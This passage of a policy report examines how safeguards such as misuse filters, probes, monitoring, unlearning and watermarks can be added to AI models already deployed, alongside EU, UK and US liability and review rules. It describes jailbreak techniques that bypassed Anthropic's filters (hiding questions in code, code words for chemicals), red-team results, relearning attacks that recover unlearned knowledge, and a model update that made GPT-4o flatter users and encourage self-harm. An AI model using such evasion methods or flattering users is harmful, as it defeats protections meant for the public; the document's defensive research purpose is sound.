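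The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) doesn't apply to models already on the market. Its consolidated text, after a correction in May 2026, covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The Directive matters for retrofitting because it will apply to newer models as they age.

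A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. Article 11 removes this defence if the defect results from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and is within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer has that control for as long as it can supply updates, either itself or through someone else, as a company that hosts its own model clearly can.

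Suppose a company launches a hosted chatbot in January 2027 without a good misuse filter, and a cheap one becomes available a year later. The company doesn't add it, and someone then uses the chatbot to plan an attack that injures a bystander. Under Article 7, the bystander can win only if the chatbot lacked the safety that people were entitled to expect. The existence of a better product or upgrade is not enough on its own.

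The company's continuing control of the chatbot helps the bystander, because the court doesn't have to judge a product by the safety expectations at its release if the manufacturer still controls it. If the court found the chatbot defective because of the missing filter, the company could not defend itself by showing that the chatbot had been safe in January 2027. The attacker's part in the harm would not reduce the company's liability either.

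However, the meaning of "maintain" is open to dispute. A company could argue that it only has to patch newly discovered jailbreaks, which keeps a model about as safe as people thought it was. On this reading, it would not have to add a filter against attacks the model never resisted, because that would make the model safer than it has ever been. A court might agree unless public expectations had risen in the meantime.

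The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, as lawmakers stated in a recital reproduced by the legal database Lexaris. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes that duty for many digital products. Under the Directive, a company may leave an old model unchanged but must pay compensation if the model proves defective and injures someone. The risk of such claims gives the company a financial reason to retrofit, but a limited one, because liability normally ends ten years after release and doesn't cover purely financial losses.

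The Directive exempts free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. A university that published a model for research would probably qualify for the exemption. A company that gives its weights away might not, because the Directive also covers products that businesses supply free of charge. Lawmakers also described open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone may use, modify and redistribute, and many open-weight models don't meet that description.

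Even a commercial publisher of weights isn't liable for a missing update if supplying or installing it was beyond its control, for example because the owner of a copy didn't install it. But the publisher can still release a corrected version, so it would be in a stronger position if it had published a fix.

### The UK, California and New York

None of these jurisdictions imposes a general duty to retrofit AI models. The UK has no statute specifically for general-purpose models, and its health and safety duties for AI at work fall mainly on the employer rather than the model's developer.

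California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework, report on each new model when they release it and notify the state of serious incidents. They must also follow their own frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to add safeguards to models already in use could break the law by not adding them. This gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have brought it close to California's approach.

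### Whether the law should spare older products

One argument for exempting older products is that their makers relied on the rules of the time. A developer that lawfully trained a model in 2023 could not have planned for a duty that lawmakers adopted in 2026. Its customers may also have built software around the model, and a required change to the model could break that software.

Another reason for a fixed cut-off date is legal certainty, since everyone knows which rules apply. A duty that tightens with each technical advance leaves providers unsure whether last year's model is still lawful. Lawmakers used similar reasoning to justify the ten-year limit in the Product Liability Directive. They thought it unreasonable to hold manufacturers liable indefinitely, because products age and safety standards rise.

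But a dangerous model does the same harm whether its developer released it before or after a deadline. Exempting older products also encourages companies to rush products out before the rules apply. If a significant change ends the exemption, as it does for high-risk systems, a company has a reason not to improve its product. New copies of an unchanged high-risk system can also be exempt, so the exemption may last long after the first customers have stopped using the system.

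Companies that host AI models have a weaker argument than most makers of physical products that they relied on the law in force at release, because they keep running the model and earning money from it, whereas a manufacturer usually gives up control of a machine when it sells it. Providers of general-purpose models have also had plenty of warning, since the AI Act will have been in force for three years by August 2027, and companies that released models in its first year already knew which duties were coming.

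These arguments make a better case for a transition period than for a permanent exemption, and the length of that period should depend on what the provider has to change. Four months may be enough to start marking outputs, but retraining can cost about as much as developing the model did, so the Commission was right to allow for this. The EU's approach is weaker where a provider cannot retrain and its model doesn't pose systemic risk. That provider must explain what information is missing, but it has no general duty to look for a cheaper safeguard that would remove some of the risk. HSE would expect the owner of an old chemical plant to look for one.

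## When a developer must look again

A duty to look for better safeguards has little effect unless the developer also has to look at particular times. British nuclear operators review their plants at fixed intervals, and sooner if something happens that could change their conclusions. AI developers have begun to promise similar reviews, but mostly to check whether a model has become more dangerous, not whether a better safeguard now exists.

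### Periodic safety review

Nuclear site licences in Great Britain require operators to arrange "periodic and systematic review and reassessment of safety cases". The licence condition doesn't set an interval, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide *Safety cases* (June 2026) says reviews should be no more than ten years apart unless the operator has a robust justification. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Periodic Safety Review for Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) also gives ten years as the typical interval.

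The operator compares the plant with current standards, and the safety case with the plant as it is now. It also assesses whether the existing protection will be good enough until the next review or until closure. ONR's *Periodic Safety Review (PSR)* (2022), a more detailed guide that the 2026 guide replaced, told operators to state the cut-off date for the standards and information they had considered.

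Checking the real plant matters because safety documents can go out of date without anyone noticing. The 2026 guide reprints criticisms from Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the 2006 loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, which killed 14 service personnel. He found that some safety cases for old aircraft described their original design and ignored their age. The Nimrod's safety case could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by reviewing only its pre-release tests after customers have connected the model to new tools and attackers have found new jailbreaks.

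The review lists shortfalls, where the plant's protection is worse than relevant good practice or doesn't meet the law. The operator considers their combined effect, because several may have the same cause, and prioritizes the improvements that would do most for overall safety. ONR doesn't want this ranking to delay obviously beneficial work. If a shortfall seriously compromises safety, the operator must act immediately, even if the review is unfinished.

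ONR's example timetable for a high-hazard site covers about five years. The operator finishes its plan two years before submitting the review, and a year later it has identified the significant improvements and started work on them. It should usually complete the necessary improvements by the time ONR announces its decision, a year after submission, and any outstanding work about two years after the decision.

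An operator may leave a shortfall in place for the usual ALARP reasons. But under the ONR's 2022 guide, the operator was to assume at least ten more years of normal operation when weighing the benefit of a fix, unless it had guaranteed a shutdown date. It also needed "very strong ALARP arguments" if it had still not carried out a recommendation from an earlier review.

### How often to review an AI model

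Most AI models would never reach a ten-year review. Anthropic sold access to Claude 3 Opus through its API for 22 months, from March 2024 to January 2026, and to Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a year from February 2025. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 through its API for less than five months, from February to July 2025. ONR's five-year timetable for a single review is more than twice as long as any of these periods.

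One way to adapt the nuclear cycle is to keep its proportions. The operator of a plant that runs for 40 years reviews it about every ten years, a quarter of its life. On the same basis, a developer would review a model every three months if it expected to sell the model for a year, and every five or six months if it expected to do so for 22 months.

The pace of technical change is a better guide to how often to review than the model's expected life. ONR justified the ten-year interval by the likely changes in standards, technology, operating experience and how people use the plant during that time. Anthropic published a misuse filter that needs much less compute only 11 months after the original, so a developer reviewing yearly could have missed it for most of a year. A review at least every six months seems reasonable for a widely used model. Reviews should continue as long as people use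 the model, which for open weights may be long after the developer stops offering it.

When reviews are frequent, some can be small. In its 2022 guide, ONR expected smaller reviews every one to three years, besides the ten-yearly one, to consider incidents and the combined effect of modifications. An AI developer could do most of this work continuously and leave the full comparison with current safeguards for the six-monthly review.

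### Events that should reopen the question

Nuclear operators can bring a review forward if standards change significantly or if experience anywhere in the world suggests a problem. Five events should likewise bring forward an AI model's review. Each gives the developer a reason to consider a safeguard, but the developer still needs evidence that the safeguard is ready to install.

An incident is the most obvious reason to look again, even if it involves a competitor's model, because the same jailbreak may work on the developer's own. The incident shows that the protection failed, but not what would fix it. The developer should test the proposed safeguard by replaying the harmful exchanges, along with variations an attacker might try next. It should also check whether the existing safeguard was switched on, since protection can fail simply because it is off, as happened with the train protection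 in the Southall rail crash.

A model can also turn out to be capable of more than its developer knew. Even if the weights stay the same, new tools or more computing time per answer can let the model do things it couldn't do at release, and better tests can reveal an ability it had all along. A filter that blocked the old dangers may not block a new one. Before relying on the filter, the developer should have testers who know about the new ability try to get past the filter and use that ability.

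A published safeguard with measured results justifies a review, but the results may come from a small test on a different model. Stronger evidence would include attacks by people with a reason to succeed, and a count of wrongful refusals in real traffic. Anthropic has some evidence of the first kind. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, between April and September 2026 it ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find jailbreaks, on its biological weapons classifiers. In October it reported that its automated system for finding jailbreaks had met the goal of at least matching all the bounty hunters combined. Anthropic judged that comparison itself, and another developer would still have to test the classifiers on its own model. Even so, months of attacks by paid outsiders are much stronger evidence about a filter than results on a typical paper's test set.

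When a developer rejects a safeguard as too expensive, it can record the cost at which it would change its decision. With a proportion factor of 3 and a risk valued at £2 million, for instance, a £10 million filter can wait, but the developer should look again when the cost falls to £6 million. It should measure the cost on its own servers with its normal traffic, because a percentage from someone else's paper is only a rough guide. The total should include the costs of installation and wrongful refusals.

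The last event is adoption by other developers. HSE doesn't treat a measure as good practice just because one firm has adopted it, but if several developers use a filter, the others should at least find out why. The best evidence is several months of ordinary use on comparable models, with published results. An announcement, or a trial with a few selected customers, is much weaker evidence. Adoption is also weak evidence that the filter will work on a model with a different design.

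### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in its *AI Act Documents*, applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs who led the drafting assumed it would cover about 5 to 15 providers.

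The chapter covers models already on the market. Signatories agree to assess risk throughout a model's life. They run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set time or a change in who can use the model, and monitor it after release. The full risk assessment applies to a new release or a significant update, for example, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signatories must also repeat the full assessment if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined".

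That case is part of the Model Report, which each signatory sends to the EU's AI Office before releasing a model. The chapter's examples of grounds for updating the report include material changes in what the model can do or how people use it, better testing methods, and serious incidents or near misses, even on a similar model. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the signatory must add safeguards, reassess the model, and restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary.

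None of these examples involves a better safeguard becoming available. The omission makes sense because the Code's test is whether the risk is acceptable. A new filter doesn't make an old model more dangerous, so a risk that was acceptable before the filter appeared is normally still acceptable afterwards. A signatory could therefore knowingly leave a cheap, effective filter out of an older model and still have a good argument that it had followed the Code, though not that the risk was ALARP.

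The AI Office could reply that the examples aren't exhaustive, and that each signatory must state in its report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, where it could list the arrival of a better safeguard. Signatories also recognise in a recital that appropriate measures will often require "at least the state of the art", and they must assess their overall safety framework at least every 12 months. These provisions help, but an explicit trigger would be much harder to overlook. The chairs recommended reviewing the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the next review would be a good time to add one.

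The Code also requires an update every six months, but only for a signatory's most capable models. Even those are exempt if their capabilities, behavioural tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report. An old, unchanged model is therefore the least likely to get a scheduled review, even though it is the most likely to lack newer safeguards.

### The companies' own frameworks

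Anthropic has made the clearest commitment to regular review. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary, introduced Risk Reports in February 2026. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic must publish a report covering its publicly deployed models every three to six months. The reports remain in version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026 (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

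Older models may still get little attention. The chapter on misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concentrates on Mythos 5 and an unnamed second model, and has about a page on the others. A page may be enough for this risk if the older models are less capable, but it would be a poor way to assess misuse, because a less capable model with an old filter can be easier to abuse than a more capable model with a new one.

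*Indicator Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025) compares company policies, including version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's framework, adopted in April 2025, applies mainly to new and updated deployments. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if it significantly changes how it deploys the model, for example by allowing customers to fine-tune it. A better filter becoming available would not count as such a change.

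Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also covers the period after release. The company may update a model's safety case and safeguards if its monitoring shows a need, but the company itself decides whether to do so.

These commitments require Anthropic to reassess its deployed models regularly, and the other two companies to do so in some circumstances. None of them requires a company to install a better safeguard when one becomes available. A company could leave an old model unchanged and still meet its reporting commitments, as long as it explained its reasons every few months.

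### How a missed trigger comes to light

Suppose a company launches a model with a new misuse filter in March 2027 but keeps selling the previous model, without the filter, at a lower price. The launch is good evidence that the company knew about the filter, had tested it and could afford to run it. Anyone who compares the two models can ask why the older one lacks it.

The AI Office is in the best position to make the comparison. Under the Code, a Model Report must describe the versions of the model on the market and how their safeguards differ. It must also describe any new safeguards the signatory intends to add to later versions and more advanced models, so the office may learn about the filter before the launch. If the company treats the successor as a separate model, the difference may not appear in either report, but the office can compare the two reports.

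Outsiders see less, because signatories publish only summaries of these reports, and only where necessary. They can still compare the safety documents that companies publish with each model, or try the same jailbreaks on both models. Signatories may not retaliate against independent evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

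The company may have a good reason for not adding the filter to the older model. That model may be too weak to give dangerous help, or the filter may depend on internal features that only the new model has. But the company should have written down its reason when it launched the new model. An explanation that first appears after a complaint suggests that nobody considered the question at launch.

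If a developer launches a model with a new safeguard and doesn't consider adding it to older models, the omission may come to light only after someone has been hurt. Signatories must make an initial report of a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm, and later provide an analysis of its causes, including any safeguards that failed or that the attacker got round. Investigators will probably find out if the newer model's filter would have stopped the attack. A developer can avoid this by checking at every launch whether the new model's safeguards should be added to each older model it still sells.

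## Which safeguards can be added after deployment and which need retraining

A company that hosts a model can add most safeguards without retraining it, and some take less than a day. Once a model has learned something dangerous, such as how to make a weapon, its developer can usually stop it from sharing that knowledge, but nobody has a reliable way to remove it from the finished weights. The outermost safeguards control who may use the model, and the innermost is the choice of data for its first training.

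### Account checks, rate limits and instructions

Account checks control who can use a hosted model. The host can ask customers to verify their identity, suspend those who break its rules, and reserve risky features for organisations it has vetted. It can introduce or remove basic checks within days, though vetting every existing customer takes longer. In its threat intelligence report of September 2026, Anthropic described operations it had disrupted since December 2025, from fraud to biological misuse. All but one involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable and Mythos classes. That pattern may only reflect how many people use each model, but it means a developer shouldn't limit account checks to its most capable models.

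Rate limits cap the number of requests an account can make in a given time. They help against people who look for jailbreaks by trial and error. When attackers tested Anthropic's 2026 filter, they made about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. At an illustrative limit of 200 attempts a day, one account would have needed nearly three years to make that many. A limit does little against someone who already has a working jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), a would-be weapon maker would probably need dozens of questions over weeks or months, which is fewer than many ordinary customers ask.

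System instructions are text that the host's software places before each conversation to tell the model how to behave. The host can write them for its own app, and customers who build apps on the model can write their own. New instructions take minutes to write but longer to test, and deleting them restores the old behaviour.

Adding instructions to a deployed model can improve or worsen its behavior. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports some results both with the company's own instructions, as on claude.ai, and without them, as on the API. In a test of whether Claude answers matched requests from opposite political sides equally well, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 86.2% without the instructions and 95.7% with them. But in a test of long conversations about elections, Claude Haiku 4.5 responded appropriately throughout 93% of conversations without the instructions and 87% with them. A developer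 therefore has to test new instructions on each model. The instructions also don't apply when people use the model through other companies' apps, and a jailbreak can bypass them.

### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is often a smaller language model and needs only the text, so a host can use the same filter with a new model or an old one. People who run an open-weight model can also install a filter, but they can disable it just as easily (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

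A host can quickly update a filter it already has in place. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from an earlier test by human attackers and split them by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the older half, and Anthropic trained a new filter on them. On the newer half, the share of successful attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%. Creating the new filter took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though Anthropic says that deploying one can take days. The update also raised wrongful refusals on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

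A first installation takes longer because the host has to connect the filter to every route by which people reach the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic had missed that route, though the filters may have worked perfectly on customers' traffic.

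### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic trains its filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to generate thousands of harmless and harmful examples, and the filters learn to distinguish them. One filter checks the request. Another scores the answer after every token (a word or part of a word), so it can stop the model mid-sentence. Anthropic can cover a new danger by changing the list and retraining the filters, without modifying the model.

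*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and reports tests of two versions. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack one of them, a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 took an active part, spending thousands of hours in total. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer by comparing it with what a model without safeguards would give.

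No attacker got the guarded model to answer all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model. The most successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example by getting very long answers that happened to contain some of the expected facts. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on claude.ai, which made it far too strict to sell.

The more practical version used smaller filters and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues ran automated tests on it with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from its training. This version cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to under 5% and increased computing by 23.7%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 extra refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to all four kinds of weapon, the filter refused about 1.74% of traffic.

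The thousands of hours of human attacks therefore tested the high-overhead prototype, and no human attackers had targeted the version with low overhead. Anthropic later held a public challenge with chemical weapons filters. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, four did so on all eight, and each needed at least 33 hours. The filters Anthropic then prepared for release blocked 98.3% of a set of recorded attacks, even though they were smaller and refused less. An earlier system that had withstood human testing blocked 93.1%.

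### The cheaper successor

Cunningham and colleagues first found two ways past the older filters. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to put it back together. Or the attacker could have the model use code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals, so that the answer looked harmless on its own. These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of hard science questions, two attacks of this kind cut Claude Opus 4's score from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

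The researchers' remedy was a filter that reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat than the older pair of filters but needed 50% more computing. To reduce the computing needed, they first put a less demanding filter in front of it, then replaced that front filter with a probe, a simple test of the model's internal activity.

For each token, the probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*),

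where *a* is the list of activations (the numbers the model computes anyway while writing), *w* and *b* are numbers the probe learned in training, and σ converts the result to a probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. Cunningham and colleagues give an example with Google's Gemma 3 models, in which a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate filter about 8 billion. In Anthropic's system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger filter, and the final score combines the judgements of both.

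Human attackers tried to get each design to answer eight weapons questions. The researchers counted a weakness as serious if a single attack produced answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Added computing (older filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters, reading requests and answers separately | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
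| One filter, reading both together | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap filter first, larger filter second | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger filter second | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and easy to believe, but the other improvements need more careful reading. Anthropic compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% of early 2025, a fall of 87%. However, the older design in the table, which Anthropic had rebuilt and retuned, had a rate of only 0.073%, so most of the fall came before the probe. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two designs it replaced.

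Despite the 198,000 attempts, the evidence on protection is limited. If the final system were no better than the older filters, attackers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in that many attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. This is fairly good evidence that reading questions and answers together helps, but it doesn't establish that the probe adds protection. The questions, payments and guarded models also changed between tests. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the design without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

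A probe is harder to retrofit than a text filter because it works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. A company could put its existing text filter around an old model immediately, but it would have to train and test a new probe for that model. Whoever runs the weights can train a probe, but a customer with only API access normally cannot.

### Which models received the filters

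In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model Anthropic released with these filters. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the filters as a precaution, since the company couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. At first the filters covered only biological weapons. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under a lower safety standard that doesn't require the filters.

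Before launching Claude Opus 4, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its new filters on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was already on sale. The filters evidently worked with the older model, but Anthropic used them on it only for testing because it judged Sonnet 3.7 too far below its danger threshold to need them.

The cheaper successor ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic for a month starting in December 2025. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was also using filters on its smallest model. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5, while Claude Opus 5.5 has broader ones that also limit some legitimate biology research. Anthropic describes these protections as automated filters but does not say which design they use.

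A host can also change its filters after release. Anthropic revised the biology filters on Claude Fable 5 but still sends requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the less capable Opus 5.

Anthropic's standard depends on what a model can do, so a model below the threshold can go without a filter no matter how little compute the filter needs.

### Monitoring a whole session

Filters and probes have to run while the user waits. Monitoring is done afterwards on stored records, so the host can use slower, more accurate classifiers and compare many requests from the same account. This helps against people who split a dangerous project into questions that look innocent one at a time. Monitoring can't stop the first harmful answer, but the host can suspend the account and use the attack to improve its filters.

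A host that keeps records can add monitoring to a running service, as Anthropic did with a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons, developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration. Only a host with such records can monitor in this way, and privacy commitments limit how much it keeps. Building a new classifier may take weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks in 2026 and built a new monitoring classifier for them during that time.

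### Further fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, for example on dangerous requests followed by refusals, is the first step that changes the model itself. It usually takes days or weeks, including testing whether the model has become worse at something else. It may also be unclear whether the law treats the result as a new product.

A refusal learned in this way leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Sharma and colleagues compared layers of protection on a sample of requests from people trying to beat their filters. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the requests, and safety training reduced this only to about 14%. Adding a filter on requests cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second filter on answers cut it to 0.5%. The gap is large, even though the sample favours filters somewhat because the attackers had disguised their requests.

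Training works better against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent will read. In one test without external safeguards, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts was 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.1% against its successor, Haiku 5.5. Fine-tuning the old model might have achieved part of this improvement, but Anthropic delivered it in a new model, so customers who stay on Haiku 4.5 don't benefit.

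A host can reverse fine-tuning if it keeps the earlier weights. Casper and colleagues recount that OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o in April 2025, after outsiders found that an update had made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm.

### Why unlearning tends to hide knowledge

A common unlearning method runs training in reverse on a chosen set of examples, so that the model gets worse at them, while training it normally on others to preserve its remaining abilities. Direct editing instead changes the weights that seem to hold a particular fact. Both methods cost far less than training a new model.

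Another weakness they share is that training measures only the model's answers, so it can change the weights to block an answer without erasing the knowledge behind it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning research, describes evidence that this kind of fine-tuning mainly changes how the last layers turn stored knowledge into output.

In 2024, Deeb and Roger designed a test that distinguishes hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) explains the procedure. The researcher splits a set of facts into two parts, *T* and *V*, and has the model unlearn both. An attacker then fine-tunes the model on *T* alone, and the researcher tests it on *V*. Since the fine-tuning didn't include the facts in *V*, any that return must have survived in the weights. With the best unlearning methods of the time, the recovery rate was above 88%.

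Later work supports this. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) made the 3-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2 unlearn 5% of a dataset, then retrained it on 10% or 30% of the forgotten examples. Much of the knowledge in the other forgotten examples came back. In most of the unlearned models, some of it returned even after retraining on harmless data. The researchers also found that unlearning mostly strengthened influences that push the model away from the right answer, and did much less to weaken those that lead towards it.

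Unlearning methods that score better before an attack can still be vulnerable to one. *BLADE* (2026) introduced a method that scored 0.97 out of 1 in one test of forgetting unwanted facts while keeping the rest, compared with 0.83 for the next best. Both methods scored lower after the researchers retrained the models once on the forgotten examples. That attack is harder to interpret than Deeb and Roger's, because retraining on the same facts could teach them to the model again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* attributes the vulnerability to changes in the most prominent patterns of the model's activity, which retraining easily reverses. It proposes changing less prominent patterns as well, and those changes largely survived retraining.

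Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to recover knowledge that unlearning hid but didn't remove. Hidden knowledge matters less in a hosted model, because users who can only send requests can't retrain the weights. If unlearning stops the model from answering, and filters catch most attempts to get round it, the host may not need to know whether the knowledge has gone. But *SoK* reports that cleverly worded prompts can bring forgotten material back. A host that sells fine-tuning also gives customers a way to recover it, and the host's own next update might do so by accident, so the host should repeat its tests after every round of training.

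### Filtering the training data

The most fundamental safeguard is to filter the pre-training data. Only someone able to train the model from the beginning can do this, and training a leading model takes months. The filtering itself takes little computing power. Casper and colleagues cite a method that used less than 1% as much as the training that followed. But the developer may not discover until the end of training that the filter missed something.

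Data filtering seems to work best for keeping whole fields of technical knowledge out of a model and less well for preventing habits such as rudeness. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous material that a user supplies.

The times for filters in the table come from Anthropic's experience, and the others are rough estimates.

| Safeguard | Who can add it | Time to add | Can it be undone? | What it leaves untouched |
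|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and rate limits | Host | Days, or longer to vet existing customers | Yes, at once | What the model tells approved users |
| System instructions | Host or app builder | Minutes to write, longer to test | Yes, at once | Other apps, and many jailbreaks |
| Filters on requests and answers | Host or app builder | Hours to days for an update, months for a first system | Yes, at once | Routes without the filter, and new disguises |
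| Probes | Whoever runs the weights | Days to weeks for each model | Yes, at once | Attacks that don't show in the activity it reads |
| Session monitoring | Host that keeps records | Weeks | Yes, at once | Harm done before anyone notices |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights and training skills | Days to weeks | Yes, with a copy of the old weights | The underlying knowledge |
| Unlearning and direct editing | Anyone with the weights and training skills | Days to weeks | Yes, sometimes by accident | Much of the knowledge, in hidden form |
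| Filtering pre-training data | Original developer | Months, for a new model | Only by teaching the missing material | Existing copies, and material that users supply |

### Adding a watermark later

A watermark is a hidden signal that lets software recognise AI-generated material. The EU's marking rule will soon apply to older generators, so their providers need to know whether they can add a watermark without retraining.

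The host of an image generator can add watermarks after deployment. It runs a second program that slightly changes the pixels of each finished picture, in a pattern that a detector recognises but people don't see. The generator's weights stay the same, so this also works with older generators. The host can also attach a label to the file, but a screenshot removes it.

Text has no pixels to adjust, so the host has to influence the choice of words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and separate software picks one. In one well-known scheme, this software uses a secret key and the preceding words to mark part of the vocabulary as "green", then makes green tokens slightly more likely. A detector with the key counts them. If a share γ of tokens would be green by chance, and a text of *T* tokens contains *G* green ones, the detector computes

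*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)).

Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a 200-token passage contains 130 green tokens. Unwatermarked text would contain about 100 by chance, so *z* is about 4.2, a score such text would reach less than once in 50,000 times. The watermark works poorly on short texts and on answers with only one natural wording, and a thorough paraphrase can remove it. But the host can add it to an old model by changing the software that picks the tokens.

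Neither method works reliably for downloaded weights. The program that marks the pictures or picks the words runs on the user's computer, and the user can delete it. To make the signal part of the weights, the developer has to fine-tune the model, for example on watermarked text, or retrain the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels. The developer then has to publish the new version and persuade people to use it. Anyone who fine-tunes that version may weaken the signal, and copies people downloaded earlier will keep producing unmarked text and images.

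## Weighing the cost of a retrofit against the risk it removes

A developer that could add a safeguard to a hosted model still has to decide whether it is worth the cost. British guidance on reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is detailed enough for developers to calculate the answer, although no law requires AI developers to do so. The result depends heavily on how long the model will stay in service, which the developer usually decides.

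### The formula

By analogy with ALARP, the developer should fit the safeguard unless

*C* > *D* × (*B* × *T* − *I*).

Here *C* is the total cost over the model's remaining life, *B* is the value of the harm avoided each month, and *T* is the number of months left. *I* is any harm that installing the safeguard causes, and *D* is the disproportion factor, also called the proportion factor. The formula suits hosted models, because a developer that has released the weights can't control how long the model stays in use or who installs the safeguard.

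HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* limits the cost, *C*, to what the measure needs, with "no gold plating", and requires owners to subtract any savings. Under ONR's approach to planned shutdowns, a developer that connects a filter during a routine server update should count only the cost of the extra work.

Under this test, a developer can count only its own costs. If a filter wrongly refuses a chemist's harmless question and she cancels her subscription, the developer can count the lost revenue but not her wasted time. This is a weakness when the test is applied to AI, because much of the harm from wrongful refusals falls on users.

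To estimate *B*, the developer multiplies the probability of each kind of harm by its value in money. HSE's example is a chemical plant where an explosion could kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values, including about £1.3 million per death, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would not have to spend more than about £93,000. A terrible accident can justify very little spending if it is unlikely enough, so the amount worth spending depends heavily on whether the probability is right.

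*I* includes harm that the safeguard moves elsewhere. HSE gives the example of a fan that protects workers by blowing fumes outside, where the public breathes them. Because workers and the public face the same hazard, the owner subtracts the public's added risk from the workers' benefit. Similarly, a filter on one AI model could push misusers towards an older, unfiltered model from the same company.

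Some blocked users would go to a competitor. ONR excludes risks outside the duty-holder's undertaking from the balance, so on this approach the developer could not reduce *B* to account for those users. This overstates the filter's overall benefit, but allowing the reduction would be worse, because every developer could then point to the others' unprotected models and none would have to act.

### Choosing the disproportion factor

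In its evidence to the Sizewell B inquiry, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, about 2 for lower risks to the public and about 10 for higher ones. HSE describes all three as rules of thumb. In its withdrawn guidance for chemical sites, it admitted that how the factor changes with risk was "still unclear".

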